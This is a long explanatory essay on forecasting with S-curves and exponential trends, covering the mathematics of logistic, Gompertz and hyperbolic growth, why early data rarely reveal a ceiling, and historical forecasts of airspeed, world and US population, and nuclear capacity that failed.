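# Will a growth trend level off? Judging S-curves against continuing trends in technology, AI capability and digital persuasion

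## What it means for a growth trend to level off

Many quantities grow by a roughly constant percentage for years and then slow down. Examples include the number of people who have caught a new disease and sales of a new appliance. Plotted against time, such a quantity traces an S-curve, or sigmoid. It rises ever faster, passes an inflection point where the gain per unit of time is greatest, and then slows towards a ceiling. The early data also fit an exponential trend, which has a constant doubling time and no ceiling, so a forecaster who has only those data must decide how far to extend the rise.

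Forecasters and their readers disagree about what follows from the fact that growth ends. Some argue that an exponential is always the wrong model, because self-reinforcing growth eventually uses up the resources it depends on. They consider a model that shows only the rising part incomplete, and say that readers who trust it make bad investments. Others agree that growth ends but don't think this helps with forecasting. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 blog essay about AI forecasts, grants that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids but objects that this leaves the date open. The essay describes a chart with a rising line and, above it, a level marked "High". Pointing out that the line must bend does not show that it will bend below that level.

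Defenders of exponential forecasts also compare them to calculating where a thrown ball will land. Gravity weakens with height, but the calculation treats it as constant because the ball never climbs high enough for the difference to matter. Critics reply that in most growth forecasts the ignored effect does eventually matter, often within years or decades, and that a modeller who expects otherwise should give a reason. Both sides agree that growth has a limit, but they disagree about how far away it is and whether a forecaster who doesn't know the distance should include the limit in the forecast.

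### Five kinds of growth

Linear growth adds the same amount in every unit of time. Its formula is y = a + bt, where y is the level, t is time, a is the starting level and b is the amount added per unit of time. For example, savings grow linearly when someone puts 50 euros into a drawer each month.

Exponential growth adds the same percentage in every unit of time. The level after time t is y = Ce^(kt), where C is the starting level, k is the proportional growth rate and e is a constant, about 2.718. The doubling time is 0.693 divided by k. Money at 7% compound interest doubles about every ten years, whether the account holds a hundred euros or a million.

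Logistic growth is almost exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling L. Its formula is y = L/(1 + e^(-k(t - t0))), where t0 is the date of the inflection point. For example, a rumour in a school of 1,000 pupils spreads fast while few pupils have heard it, slows once most have, and cannot reach more than 1,000 people.

A Gompertz curve also levels off at a ceiling, but it is asymmetric: y = L × e^(-e^(-k(t - t0))). It is steepest at 36.8% (1/e) of its ceiling, while a logistic curve is steepest at half. Tjørve and Tjørve (2017), in *The use of Gompertz models in growth analyses, and new Gompertz-model approach*, trace it to Benjamin Gompertz, who in 1825 fitted it to the rise of death rates with age. From the 1920s, forecasters applied it to tobacco sales, railway traffic and the demand for cars. *Growth Performance Analysis of Two Italian Slow-Growing Chicken Breeds* uses it to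 describe the body weight of individual birds, with adult weight as the ceiling.

Hyperbolic growth, y = C/(T - t), is faster than exponential. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the formula goes to infinity at date T, so any real trend of this kind must break before then. Time spent in a queue rises in the same way as the arrival rate approaches capacity. If a checkout can serve 60 customers an hour and customers arrive at random, the simplest queueing model gives an average of 6 minutes from joining the queue to leaving the till when 50 arrive per hour, and an hour when 59 do.

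The ceiling inferred from an inflection point depends on which S-curve is assumed. *ASReml-based estimation of early genetic parameters in hybrid mutton sheep populations* compares the logistic, Gompertz and von Bertalanffy curves for lambs up to 210 days old. The von Bertalanffy, another standard curve in biology, is steepest at 8/27 of its ceiling. If a lamb grows fastest when it weighs 15 kilograms, the logistic curve implies an adult weight of 30 kilograms, the Gompertz 41 and the von Bertalanffy 51.

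### The logistic curve from its equation

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, write the logistic curve as the solution of a single equation:

y' = k(1 - y/L)y

Here y' is the gain per unit of time. Without the bracket, the equation would be y' = ky, which is exponential growth. The more pupils know the rumour, the more of them pass it on. The bracket is the damping term, which slows growth as the level rises. In the school, it equals the share of pupils who have not yet heard the rumour, which falls from nine in ten when 100 of the 1,000 know to one in ten when 900 know. Other processes can have damping terms of different shapes, but in logistic growth damping increases in a straight line with the level.

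To solve the equation, put everything that contains y on one side:

dy / (y(1 - y/L)) = k dt

The left side splits into two fractions, dy/y + dy/(L - y). Integrating both sides gives ln(y/(L - y)) = k(t - t0), where t0 is the time when y equals L - y, so the level is half the ceiling. Taking exponentials gives y/(L - y) = e^(k(t - t0)), and solving for y gives the logistic formula above. The ratio y/(L - y) is the growth so far divided by the growth still to come. On a logistic curve, this ratio keeps growing exponentially even as the level flattens.

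The growth rate k is the percentage growth at the beginning, before damping has any effect. The ceiling L is the level at which the damping term reaches zero. The date t0 shifts the whole curve earlier or later without changing its shape. The inflection point falls at half the ceiling because the product y(1 - y/L) in the equation is zero at y = 0 and y = L, and largest midway between them.

Dividing the equation by y gives the proportional growth rate, y'/y = k(1 - y/L), which falls in a straight line as the level rises. The rate is 90% of its starting rate, k, at a tenth of the ceiling, 50% at half the ceiling and 10% at nine tenths. A process that starts out growing 20% a year would therefore still be growing 18% a year at a tenth of its ceiling.

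### How far an exponential overshoots

Suppose a forecaster measures the early growth rate perfectly and extends it as an exponential, while the quantity in fact follows a logistic curve. Long before the inflection point the two are almost the same, and the exponential that matches the logistic there is L × e^(k(t - t0)). Dividing it by the logistic formula gives the factor by which the forecast is too high:

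1 + e^(k(t - t0))

One doubling of the exponential takes 0.693/k units of time, which makes it a convenient clock.

| Time from inflection point | Exponential, as a share of the ceiling | Logistic, as a share of the ceiling | Exponential divided by logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 doublings before | 1.6% | 1.5% | 1.016 |
| 3 doublings before | 12.5% | 11.1% | 1.125 |
| 1 doubling before | 50% | 33.3% | 1.5 |
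| At the inflection point | 100% | 50% | 2 |
| 1 doubling after | 200% | 66.7% | 3 |
| 3 doublings after | 800% | 88.9% | 9 |

Three doubling times before the inflection point, the exponential is too high by an eighth, which ordinary measurement noise can hide. Six doubling times later, it is too high by a factor of nine. If a trend doubles yearly, a forecast that looked excellent one year can therefore be useless six years later, even if the forecaster got the growth rate right. The opposite error is just as easy to make. Someone who places the inflection point at the present day when it is really six doubling times away will put the ceiling at twice the current level instead of 65 times.

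Slowing becomes visible sooner on a logarithmic axis than on a linear one. On a linear axis, the steepness of the line is the gain per unit of time, which for a logistic curve keeps increasing until the level reaches half the ceiling. On a logarithmic axis, the steepness is the proportional growth rate, so an exponential is a straight line and a logistic curve bends below it from the start. About 3.2 early doubling times before the inflection point, the logistic curve has lost a tenth of its slope on a logarithmic axis, while the same data on a linear axis still curve upward. A Gompertz curve bends even earlier because its proportional growth rate has no constant opening phase. A long straight stretch on a logarithmic axis is therefore evidence against a Gompertz curve, but it is compatible with a logistic curve far from its ceiling.

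### Four events that people call saturation

When people say that a trend has saturated, they may mean that its proportional growth has slowed, that its absolute growth has begun to fall, that its level has stopped rising, or that the measuring instrument can no longer detect a rise. On a logistic curve, proportional growth slows from the start, absolute growth falls only after the inflection point, and the level never stops rising.

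World population shows how many years can separate these events. Some models fit a hyperbolic curve to its growth up to the early 1970s. Yet according to Our World in Data's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*, the proportional growth rate peaked in 1963, at over 2% a year, and was below 1% by 2020. Absolute growth kept rising for about a quarter of a century after 1963, to nearly 90 million people a year in the late 1980s, because the smaller percentage applied to a much larger population. Absolute growth has fallen since, but Our World in Data still reports a gain of 69 million people a year, from 132 million births and 63 million deaths.

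World population is still growing. AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion* (2024) reports a United Nations projection of a peak near 10.3 billion in the 2080s, a figure that dpa's *Weltbevölkerungstag* repeated in July 2026. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) puts the peak at 10.6 billion in 2092. If either projection holds, population will peak more than a century after growth first slowed, and will then decline, whereas an S-curve stays level.

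The same figures allow a rough test of the logistic equation. The growth rate was 2.3% in 1963, when the world held about 3.2 billion people, and is 0.9% now that it holds about 8 billion. A straight line through those two points reaches zero growth at roughly 11 billion people. Demographers, using births, deaths and migration, project a somewhat lower figure. The two results are fairly close, but nobody could have drawn the line in 1963 because it depends on data from after absolute growth peaked.

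A trend can also appear to level off because the measuring instrument has reached its limit, in which case the quantity itself may not have slowed. A bathroom scale that stops at 150 kilograms shows a flat line for anyone who keeps gaining weight beyond that, and an exam with a maximum score does the same for a class that keeps learning after reaching it. This case and a real ceiling look the same on a chart, so telling them apart requires an instrument with a higher limit.

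### What a forecast has to answer

To choose between an S-curve and a continuing trend, a forecaster has to ask whether the growth has a ceiling, where that ceiling is, and whether it lies below the level that matters for the decision.

No trend grows for ever, but a trend can be unbounded in practice if it has no ceiling that matters within the forecast period. It is harder to say how high a ceiling is, and the precision needed depends on how the estimate will be used. Sandberg and colleagues observe that the height of the ceiling affects long-term plans, such as how large a company can become, but that its exact value seldom matters. Herd immunity is one exception they give, because a biased estimate of the ceiling can lead to harsh policy mistakes. The date of the inflection point is often more urgent, since a government facing an epidemic has to act before it.

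The logistic formula shows how much the answer to the third question can matter. If h is the level that matters and L is the ceiling, a logistic curve reaches h later than an exponential with the same early growth, by -log2(1 - h/L) doubling times. For a trend that doubles every year, the delay is about eight weeks (0.15 of a doubling time) if the ceiling is ten times h, one year if it is twice h, and 3.3 years if it is only a ninth above h. If the ceiling is at or below h, the curve never reaches h.

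## Why early data rarely show where the ceiling is

The calculations so far assume the ceiling is known. In practice, a forecaster usually has to estimate it from the rising part of the curve, which Sandberg and colleagues argue contains very little information about it. The damping term has hardly any effect on early observations.

### The shape of the damping

The logistic equation is one case of a more general one:

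y' = k × H(y) × y

The damping function H(y) is 1 when the level y is near zero, falls as y rises and reaches zero at the ceiling L. For the logistic curve, it is the straight line 1 - y/L. Sandberg and colleagues also require H(y)y to have a single peak, which gives the curve a single inflection point. Every function that meets these conditions produces an S-curve.

The straight line depends on an assumption about the process. In the school example, damping equals the share of pupils who have not heard the rumour only if every pupil is equally likely to talk to every other. If pupils talk mainly to classmates, those who know the rumour are soon surrounded by others who know it, and growth slows while most of the school has yet to hear it. If pupils who know it seek out those who don't, growth stays close to full speed until few are left to tell.

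Sandberg and colleagues use an extreme version of late damping:

H(y) = min(1, 2 - 2y/L)

Here H is the smaller of the two numbers. Below half the ceiling, H is 1, so growth is purely exponential. Above half the ceiling, H falls in a straight line to zero. If one pupil starts a rumour in a school of 1,000 and another starts the same rumour at the same time in a school of 10,000, this damping function gives identical counts until 500 pupils in each school know. Only then does growth slow in the smaller school. Nobody could tell the schools apart from the earlier counts, even with perfect records. Plotting the counts on a logarithmic axis would give no advance warning either, because damping begins only at the inflection point.

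Armstrong, who co-wrote the paper, had made a similar comparison in an earlier blog post, *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*. He took five curves with the same level and slope at one moment and gave four of them different damping functions: the logistic one, one weaker at first, one stronger at first, and one that switched on suddenly later. The fifth had no damping. The curves soon spread far apart, and the undamped one never levelled off.

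Even perfect data up to the inflection point may not be enough to determine the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues plot four curves that are identical until their inflection point at a level of 0.5. After that, damping increases at a different speed in each, so they level off at 1, 0.83, 0.75 and 0.67.

Such changes in damping are plausible when the first people a process reaches differ from the rest. Textbooks on technology adoption divide buyers into innovators, early adopters, an early majority, a late majority and laggards. Early sales come only from the first two groups, so if the later groups behave differently, a forecaster can't use those sales to estimate the inflection point or the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues also simulate two epidemics, each in a population split into groups of 10% and 90%. The epidemics differ in how many people are immune and how long the disease incubates,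 yet their case counts match for 18 days and then diverge strongly.

### Ceilings that are invisible and ceilings that noise hides

A ceiling is identifiable if enough data of the available kind could in principle determine it. Data from below half the ceiling can never determine it under the late damping function above, but three exact readings are enough if the forecaster knows that the curve is logistic. Modellers in biology call a quantity structurally identifiable if it can be learned in principle, and practically identifiable if it can be learned from the data one can really collect. *Think before you fit* (2025), a review of the subject, warns that weakly identifiable quantities can spoil predictions outside the range of the data.

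Prasse, Achterberg and Van Mieghem (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Predicting Epidemic Outbreaks*, give a formula for the ceiling of a logistic curve through three equally spaced readings y1, y2 and y3:

L = y1 + (y2 - y1)^2 / (y2 × Φ), where Φ = y2/y3 - y1/y2

On an exponential, the two ratios in Φ are equal, so Φ is zero and there is no ceiling. On a logistic curve far below its ceiling, Φ is only slightly above zero. The formula for the ceiling divides by Φ, so a small error in a reading can change the estimated ceiling enormously.

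The school shows how little error is needed. Suppose the rumour follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000 and an early doubling time of one hour. Starting from 10 pupils, the curve passes through 19.8 after one hour and 38.8 after two. Pupils come in whole numbers, so the record reads 10, 20 and 39, and the formula gives a ceiling of 400. Rounding alone has removed 600 pupils. A miscount by one or two has even larger effects:

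| Third count, after 10 and 20 | Ceiling from the formula |
|---|---|
| 37 | 133 |
| 38 | 200 |
| 39 | 400 |
| 40 | None: the counts double exactly |
| 41 | None: no logistic curve passes through the counts |

Prasse and colleagues measure this sensitivity for a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1. Halfway in time to the inflection point, when the level is 0.076, an error in the last of three readings changes the estimated ceiling by more than 100 times the size of the error. Their formula gives a ceiling of 1.51 if the last reading is 0.001 too high, and 0.74 if it is 0.001 too low. This is a best case because it assumes that the other two readings are exact. The estimated growth rate is much less sensitive to such errors.

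More readings help, but how much depends on the noise. To detect damping, a forecaster has to compare the gain per unit of time with the level, because the damping term is H(y) = y'/(ky). According to Sandberg and colleagues, errors of a constant absolute size disturb this ratio more than errors proportional to the level, and rare, very large errors disturb it even more. Sandberg and colleagues cite a calculation in which 30 observations with ordinary bell-shaped noise give as reliable an average as 100 billion observations with noise from a Pareto distribution, where extreme values are more common.

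Assuming that growth is logistic makes it possible to estimate the ceiling, but the extra information comes from the assumption. If the early data don't show where the ceiling is, fitting a curve that has one produces only what Sandberg and colleagues call "spurious certainty". *A cautionary tale of model misspecification and identifiability* (2025), which uses logistic growth as an example, recommends treating the form of the model as uncertain too. Doing so gave more accurate estimates and a better measure of the remaining uncertainty.

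### Early data determine the growth rate, late data the ceiling

Daly and colleagues calculated how strongly each parameter of a sigmoid growth model affects the data at each point in time. According to Sandberg and colleagues' summary, early readings are sensitive to the growth rate k and almost insensitive to the ceiling L, and this reverses after the inflection point.

In the logistic equation, the ceiling has little effect on early growth. At a tenth of the ceiling, the damping term is 0.9. If the ceiling were twice as high, the term would be 0.95 and the gain per unit of time would be only 6% larger, whereas doubling the growth rate would double the gain. At nine tenths of the ceiling, doubling the ceiling would raise the damping term from 0.1 to 0.55 and make the gain five and a half times as large. Once the curve is nearly flat, its level is close to L whatever the growth rate was.

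Early data also can't separate the ceiling, L, from the date of the inflection point, t0. Long before that date, the logistic formula is almost equal to L × e^(-k × t0) × e^(kt), so a forecaster can estimate the product L × e^(-k × t0) but not its two factors. Doubling the ceiling and moving the inflection point one doubling time later gives nearly the same early curve. Sandberg and colleagues plot the fitting error for many combinations of ceiling and date. At first, a vast range of combinations fits equally well. As more data arrive, the range shrinks to a long, narrow band, and a single best fit emerges only later.

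Studies of biological growth models find the same problem. In *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021), logistic data from the early and middle phases leave an extremely wide range of plausible ceilings, although the ceiling remains identifiable. The same number of observations gives better estimates of the growth rate and starting level if they all come from the early and middle phases than if some come from the late phase. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* reports a test with simulated clumps of cells. A logistic fit to 22 measurements from the first five days could establish only that the final size must exceed the sizes already observed.

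### Two experiments with simulated data

One can test a method of estimating ceilings by generating data from a curve with a known ceiling, adding noise and comparing the method's estimate with the true value. John D. Cook (2026) did this in *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, using a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, a growth rate of 1 and an inflection point at time 0. He drew 16 random times, calculated the curve's level at each and added bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. He planned to repeat this 1,000 times and report the range of fitted ceilings.

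| Period of the data | True level at the end | Fitted ceilings (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|
| -5 to -2 | 0.12 | The fitting program failed |
| -5 to 0 | 0.50 | The fitting program failed |
| -5 to 2 | 0.88 | 0.83 to 1.70 |
| -5 to 3 | 0.95 | 0.90 to 1.18 |

When the data ended at or before the inflection point, the program reached its limit of 800 trial evaluations without finding a best fit. More data points did not fix this, though they narrowed the range of ceiling estimates when fitting worked. Even with data up to 88% of the ceiling, at least one fit put the ceiling 70% too high. The ranges show the extremes, so a typical fit was closer.

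At time -5 in this test, the level is only 0.007 and the typical error is seven times that. Many real measurements have errors roughly proportional to the level, which would leave more information in the early data. A failed search also does not prove that the data contain no information. A reader who commented on Cook's post tried a Bayesian method, which starts from a range of plausible values and narrows it as data come in. With 10,000 points between -5 and -2, the growth rate had a 90% probability of lying between 0.91 and 1.01. The ceiling and the inflection date remained poorly determined, because a change in one could compensate for a change in the other.

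Sandberg and colleagues tested whether knowing the growth rate improves the estimate of the ceiling. They used the same logistic curve and the same amount of noise, with five readings at times -5, -4, -3, -2 and -1. Their Bayesian method started by treating all ceilings from 0 to 2, growth rates from 0 to 4 and inflection dates from -4 to 4 as equally likely. Over 500 trials, the average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88, with a standard deviation of 0.14. When they fixed the growth rate at its true value, the average was 1.04, with a standard deviation of 0.19.

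They conclude that knowing the growth rate brings the estimate closer to the truth, but the experiment supports this only weakly. The starting range of 0 to 2 is centred on the true ceiling, so a method that ignored the data would have given 1.00 every time and beaten both versions. The range also excludes ceilings above 2, which a real forecaster could seldom do. If the standard deviations describe the spread across trials, the typical error in a single trial was about the same whether the growth rate was unknown (0.18) or known (0.19). Knowing the growth rate removed most of the downward bias but made the estimates more scattered.

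### Why fitted curves level off too soon

Forecasts from S-curves tend to place the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling close to twice the current level. For a logistic curve these are the same error, because its inflection point is at half the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues show this in a simulated epidemic with an inflection point at about day 20. They fitted a new logistic curve as each day's data came in, and until about day 20 the estimated inflection date kept moving later along with the forecast date. Repeated forecasts of peak oil moved in the same way. They also cite a study from July 2020 that predicted a worldwide total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections. By September 2021 the count was at least ten times as high.

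The table of rumour counts suggests one cause. Third counts of 37, 38 and 39 give ceilings of 133, 200 and 400, all far below the true 1,000. Counts of 40 and 41 give no ceiling, so a forecaster looking for one will probably discard the fit or wait for more data. The published forecasts would then be mostly those in which noise lowered the third count and made the ceiling too low.

Twice the current level is also a natural guess for someone who knows nothing about the ceiling. If the chance that the ceiling exceeds any given multiple of the current level is one divided by that multiple, there is an even chance that it is more than double the current level. This resembles Gott's rule for guessing how long something will last, but Sandberg and colleagues point out that an S-curve spends most of its time near zero or near its ceiling, so a random moment is unlikely to find it halfway up.

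They have regularly seen true ceilings far above twice the current level, and they advise treating an estimate of the ceiling made before the inflection point as a lower bound if damping sets in late. For example, if the damping factor is min(1, 2 - 2y/L), where y is the current level and L is the ceiling, growth stays exponential until y reaches half of L. Exponential growth at level y therefore implies a ceiling of at least 2y, but the ceiling could also be 1,000y. If damping is strong as soon as the level rises above zero, they would treat the estimate as an upper bound.

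Both rules have exceptions. If growth stays exponential up to 80% of the ceiling, doubling the level at 70% gives too high an estimate. Growth on a Gompertz curve is damped from the start, yet before the inflection point the ceiling is always more than 2.7 times the current level, so doubling gives too low an estimate. The only claim that holds for every rising S-curve is that the ceiling is above the current level.

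### A slowdown that does not become a plateau

Even a clear slowdown does not necessarily mean that a ceiling is near. A simple growth model in *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models* (2026) replaces y' = ky with y' = ky^p, where p is between 0 and 1. If p is one half, y eventually grows in proportion to the square of time, so its percentage growth rate keeps falling even though y has no ceiling.

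Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic*, studied a case in which the difference mattered for policy. They modelled the first wave of COVID-19 in Spain. Standard epidemic models divide people into those who can catch the disease, those who have it, and those who have recovered or died. Their model adds healthy people in confinement, who enter at a daily rate q and leave at a daily rate p. As long as most of the population remains uninfected, the number of active cases eventually grows at the rate

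β × p/(p + q) - (r + μ)

Here β is the rate at which an infected person infects others, p/(p + q) is the share of susceptible people who remain outside confinement in the long run, and r + μ is the rate at which infected people recover or die. The curve bends whether the result is negative or positive. The epidemic shrinks if it is negative, while if it is positive, growth slows when confinement begins and then settles into a new, slower exponential.

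This model was fitted to official data from 1 to 29 March 2020. Schools had closed on 11 March, and a strict lockdown had begun on 14 March. The model matched the past well, but 74% of the parameter values compatible with the data led to continued growth and only 26% to a peak. The 95% forecast range ran from a curve that flattened to one that kept growing exponentially.

The fit's median values show how close those futures were. With β = 0.425, p = 0.007, q = 0.062 and r + μ = 0.021 per day, the doubling time lengthens from 1.7 days before confinement to 31 days in the long run. On a chart covering a few weeks, growth that slow would look like levelling off. If 0.3% of confined people left each day instead of 0.7%, the epidemic would shrink under the same formula.

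Active cases in Spain peaked around 18 April, but the government had closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, the day after the data ended, so the peak does not show that the 26% was too low. Even after the peak, with data up to 9 May, the forecast date for active cases to fall below 1,000 ranged over about three months, centred on the end of October.

Better data would not have solved the problem. Castro and colleagues used the median values to generate a complete, noise-free epidemic in which growth never stopped. When they fitted the model to the rising part, the possible futures still varied widely, and the epidemic was under control in 3% of them. Adding observations did not always narrow the range. Logistic and Gompertz curves would have hidden this uncertainty, because they always level off and cannot represent growth that slows but continues.

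### What outside knowledge restores

One remedy is to stop forecasting from fitted S-curves, but Sandberg and colleagues consider this too strict for businesses and governments, which have to decide before the evidence is conclusive. They mainly recommend using knowledge of the process from outside the time series.

If the undamped growth rate k is known independently, the ratio y'/(ky) directly measures damping so far, but it does not show how damping will continue. If the curve is also known to be symmetric, later damping can be predicted, because the upper half is the lower half rotated 180 degrees about the inflection point. This helps mainly after the inflection point, when the whole lower half is visible.

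A known ceiling is more useful early on. In a school with 1,000 pupils, if 10 know a rumour and the number doubles every hour, an exponential reaches 1,000 after about 6.6 hours. A logistic curve has its inflection point at the same time, while the late damping function has it one doubling time earlier, at 5.6 hours. For these two shapes, the forecaster can therefore date the inflection point to within an hour, although they could not have worked out the number of pupils from the early counts. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* recommends drawing the exponential up to the known ceiling, then estimating how far the real inflection point will be from the point where they meet.

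One published rule of thumb is that predictions become reliable once the level passes a third of the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues accept it only if the ceiling comes from independent evidence, because the ceilings estimated in the work that proposed the rule were far too low. For cases without such evidence, they mention a suggestion by the forecaster Theodore Modis to fit the curve several times with different weights on the data and keep the highest ceiling, which usually comes from giving recent data the most weight.

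Knowing roughly when the turning point will come can also help. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* examines the Zika outbreaks in Brazil in 2015 and 2016. Estimates of the final number of cases settled only when the data extended slightly past the turning point. But mosquitoes spread Zika, and their numbers fall sharply from May each year, so the turning point probably had to come before May 2016. When the modellers fixed the turning point at the start of February, March or April, their estimate of the final number of cases improved as the assumed date approached the real one.

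Estimates of a ceiling from outside evidence also have errors. A population that mixes evenly reaches herd immunity once a share 1 - 1/R0 of people have had the disease, where R0 is the number of people each case infects at the start of the epidemic. If early studies put R0 between 1.5 and 3, that share could be anywhere from a third to two thirds.

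## Six forecasts that failed in both directions

Forecasters have extended some growth trends far past the point where they stopped, and announced the end of others decades too early. This section covers three well-known cases of each. Most of these forecasters had good data, and several of their curves fitted it closely. They were wrong about things outside the data, such as how many children people would want, how much electricity they would buy and which rocks drillers could get oil from.

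### The airspeed record

For two decades after the Second World War, the official airspeed record doubled about every eleven years. A Gloster Meteor, an early British jet fighter, flew at 976 km/h in November 1945, and an American Lockheed YF-12A reached 3,332 km/h in May 1965. Extending that growth rate would have given a forecast of about 6,800 km/h for the summer of 1976 and about 160,000 km/h for 2026, four times the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity. In July 1976 a Lockheed SR-71, a spy plane closely related to the YF-12A, set a record of 3,530 km/h that still stands fifty years later.

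This case is a trend that people could have extended, whereas the other five are dated forecasts by named authors. Astral Codex Ten uses it to show how several generations of technology can make up one S-curve. Engineers improved propeller aircraft to their limit, then replaced them with jets. In this account, the last generation was the ramjet, which reached its limit at about 3,500 km/h, and nobody had the economic or regulatory will to develop anything better.

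The speed is right, but the SR-71 had turbojets, which have compressors. A ramjet has no compressor and relies on the aircraft's speed to compress the incoming air. At high speed, the SR-71's engines sent part of the air around the core, which is probably why people call them ramjets. Heat at the compressor inlet limited how fast the SR-71 could fly, and true ramjets can go faster.

Popular accounts also confuse the record classes. For this record, the Fédération Aéronautique Internationale, which certifies aviation records, requires an aircraft to take off under its own power. Other aircraft have flown faster, so 3,500 km/h is not a physical limit. The X-15, a piloted rocket plane released from a bomber, reached about 7,270 km/h in 1967, and NASA's uncrewed X-43A flew at almost ten times the speed of sound in 2004.

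Cost and lost demand explain the plateau better. Satellites could photograph hostile territory without risking a pilot, and missiles could deliver warheads faster than any bomber, so governments had little reason to pay for a faster aeroplane. An engineer in 1965 could have calculated how much heat the engines would stand, but forecasting the plateau also required guessing that no government would order a successor. Astral Codex Ten suggests that a smart economist could have made that guess, but gives no example of one who did.

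### World population and the date of doomsday

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, of the University of Illinois electrical engineering department, predicted in *Doomsday* (1960) that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. They used 24 population estimates covering the period from the time of Christ to 1958.

Their model reversed the logic of the logistic curve. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that humans can communicate and cooperate against nature, so a larger population might grow faster per head. They assumed that the proportional growth rate rises with the population, and the data gave them this hyperbolic curve:

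N = 179 billion / (2026.87 - t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. The curve typically differed from the 24 estimates by about 7%. They gave the date a margin of 5.5 years either way, and calculated that Napoleon, with the population figures available to him, could have predicted it to within 30 years.

For mid-2024, little more than two years before doomsday, the formula gives 76 billion people, against a true figure of 8.2 billion.

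The failure showed much earlier in the growth rate than in the total population. Under the formula, the proportional growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, so it should have been 1.6% in 1963, 2% in 1977 and 3% in 1994. The real rate peaked in 1963, well above the formula's figure, and then began to fall. But the fast growth of the 1960s had put the real population ahead of the forecast, and Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that it was still ahead in 1994. Someone who compared only the totals would have considered the forecast a success for more than thirty years, even though the growth rate had been moving the wrong way since the mid-1960s.

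The cause was a change in behaviour. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, describes the loop behind the hyperbola: more people produce more technology, which supports more people. The loop weakened because couples had fewer children than technology could have supported, which slowed population growth.

Von Foerster and colleagues wrote partly in jest and knew that their formula had to break. They said a lower birth rate would break it, and calculated that holding population steady would mean cutting the rate to about half its 1960 level, or a little over two children per family. They expected this to be extraordinarily difficult and mentioned a proposal to tax larger families heavily. The world now has about 16 births a year per 1,000 people, less than half the 1960 rate. Some governments used compulsion, most of all China's, but birth rates also fell in countries that never tried it.

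The margin of 5.5 years took the hyperbola for granted, and so left out by far the larger risk.

### Nuclear capacity in the year 2000

*Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000* (Goodman and Krymm, 1975) presented projections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that promotes and inspects civil nuclear power. The IAEA projected that the world's nuclear capacity in 2000 would most likely be 3,600 gigawatts (GW), and at most 5,300 GW. A large reactor has a capacity of about 1 GW. Actual capacity in 2000 was about 350 GW, about a tenth of the most likely figure.

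Capacity had grown from 7 GW in 1965 to 20 GW in 1970 and was expected to reach 92 GW in 1975, which meant it had doubled every 2.3 years over the last five years. The forecasters' most likely figure assumed that growth would slow to a doubling every 4.7 years, but it was still ten times too high. A forecaster can be right to expect a slowdown and still be far off by underestimating its size.

Other experts offered no useful check. In December 1974, the United States Atomic Energy Commission forecast 2,450 to 3,950 GW for 2000, and even the low end was seven times too high. Both agencies saw the same trend, and their agreement mostly reflected shared assumptions.

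One of these assumptions, made before the oil crisis of 1973, was that electricity use would keep growing by 7 or 8% a year. Semenov, Dastidar and colleagues reported in 1989, in *Growth projections and development trends for nuclear power*, that growth in the industrialised countries had been about 3% a year since the crisis. Utilities cancelled or delayed power stations they no longer needed. The accidents at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 and at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 led to costly safety reviews and increased public opposition.

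A rough calculation separates the error about electricity from the error about nuclear power's share of it. In the 1975 projection, nuclear plants made up close to 40% of the world's generating capacity in 2000, which implies a total of about 9,000 GW. By 1987 the IAEA's low projection was 503 GW of nuclear capacity in 2005, or about 12% of a total of some 4,200 GW. Between the two projections, the expected total fell by about half and the nuclear share by more than two-thirds. Even the 1987 low projection was too high, since *Nuclear power worldwide* (2007) gives 370 GW at the end of 2006.

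Goodman and Krymm had seen most of these dangers. They wrote that nobody could say how much a fourfold rise in the oil price would reduce demand, because economists had studied only small price changes. They listed high interest rates, licensing and public acceptance as constraints, and said that several of these could not yet be quantified. They also showed how unstable such forecasts were. Forecasts of American nuclear capacity in 1980 rose from 40 to 150 GW between 1962 and 1970, then fell to 102 GW by 1974.

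None of this changed the published range much. Goodman and Krymm wrote that it was prudent to give a minimum and a maximum, but they gave a reference case and a maximum. The reference case therefore served as the minimum, although it required capacity to grow 39-fold in 25 years. Although they could not have predicted Chernobyl, they could have calculated nuclear capacity with electricity demand growing by 3 or 4% a year, which would have lowered the bottom of the range considerably.

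The plateau has lasted, with world nuclear capacity at 377 GW in 2024, but it may not be permanent. Nuclear News' *IAEA again raises global nuclear power projections* (2025) reports a high-case projection in which capacity reaches 2.6 times the 2024 level by 2050.

### A ceiling for the population of the United States

*On the Rate of Growth of the Population of the United States* (Pearl and Reed, 1920) fitted a logistic curve to US census counts from 1790 to 1910 and made the curve a popular forecasting tool. Its final equation had a ceiling of 197.27 million people. The US population passed that level in the 1960s and was 281 million in 2000.

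The fit shows the bias described in the previous section. The curve's inflection point falls in 1914, four years after the last census in the data, and its ceiling is 2.1 times the 1910 population.

The forecast did very well for a generation. In *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940*, Pearl, Reed and Kish (1940) compared it with three new censuses and found it was 1.6% too high in 1920, 0.3% too low in 1930 and 3.7% too high in 1940. Since the last error was larger, they fitted a new curve to all the counts up to 1940, which lowered the ceiling to 184 million. The table compares both curves with the counts in Texas A&M's *U.S. Population Data*.

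| Year | Curve fitted to 1790–1910 (millions) | Curve fitted to 1790–1940 (millions) | Census (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 122.4 | 120.1 | 122.8 |
| 1940 | 136.3 | 132.8 | 131.7 |
| 1950 | 148.7 | 143.8 | 151.3 |
| 1970 | 167.9 | 160.4 | 203.2 |
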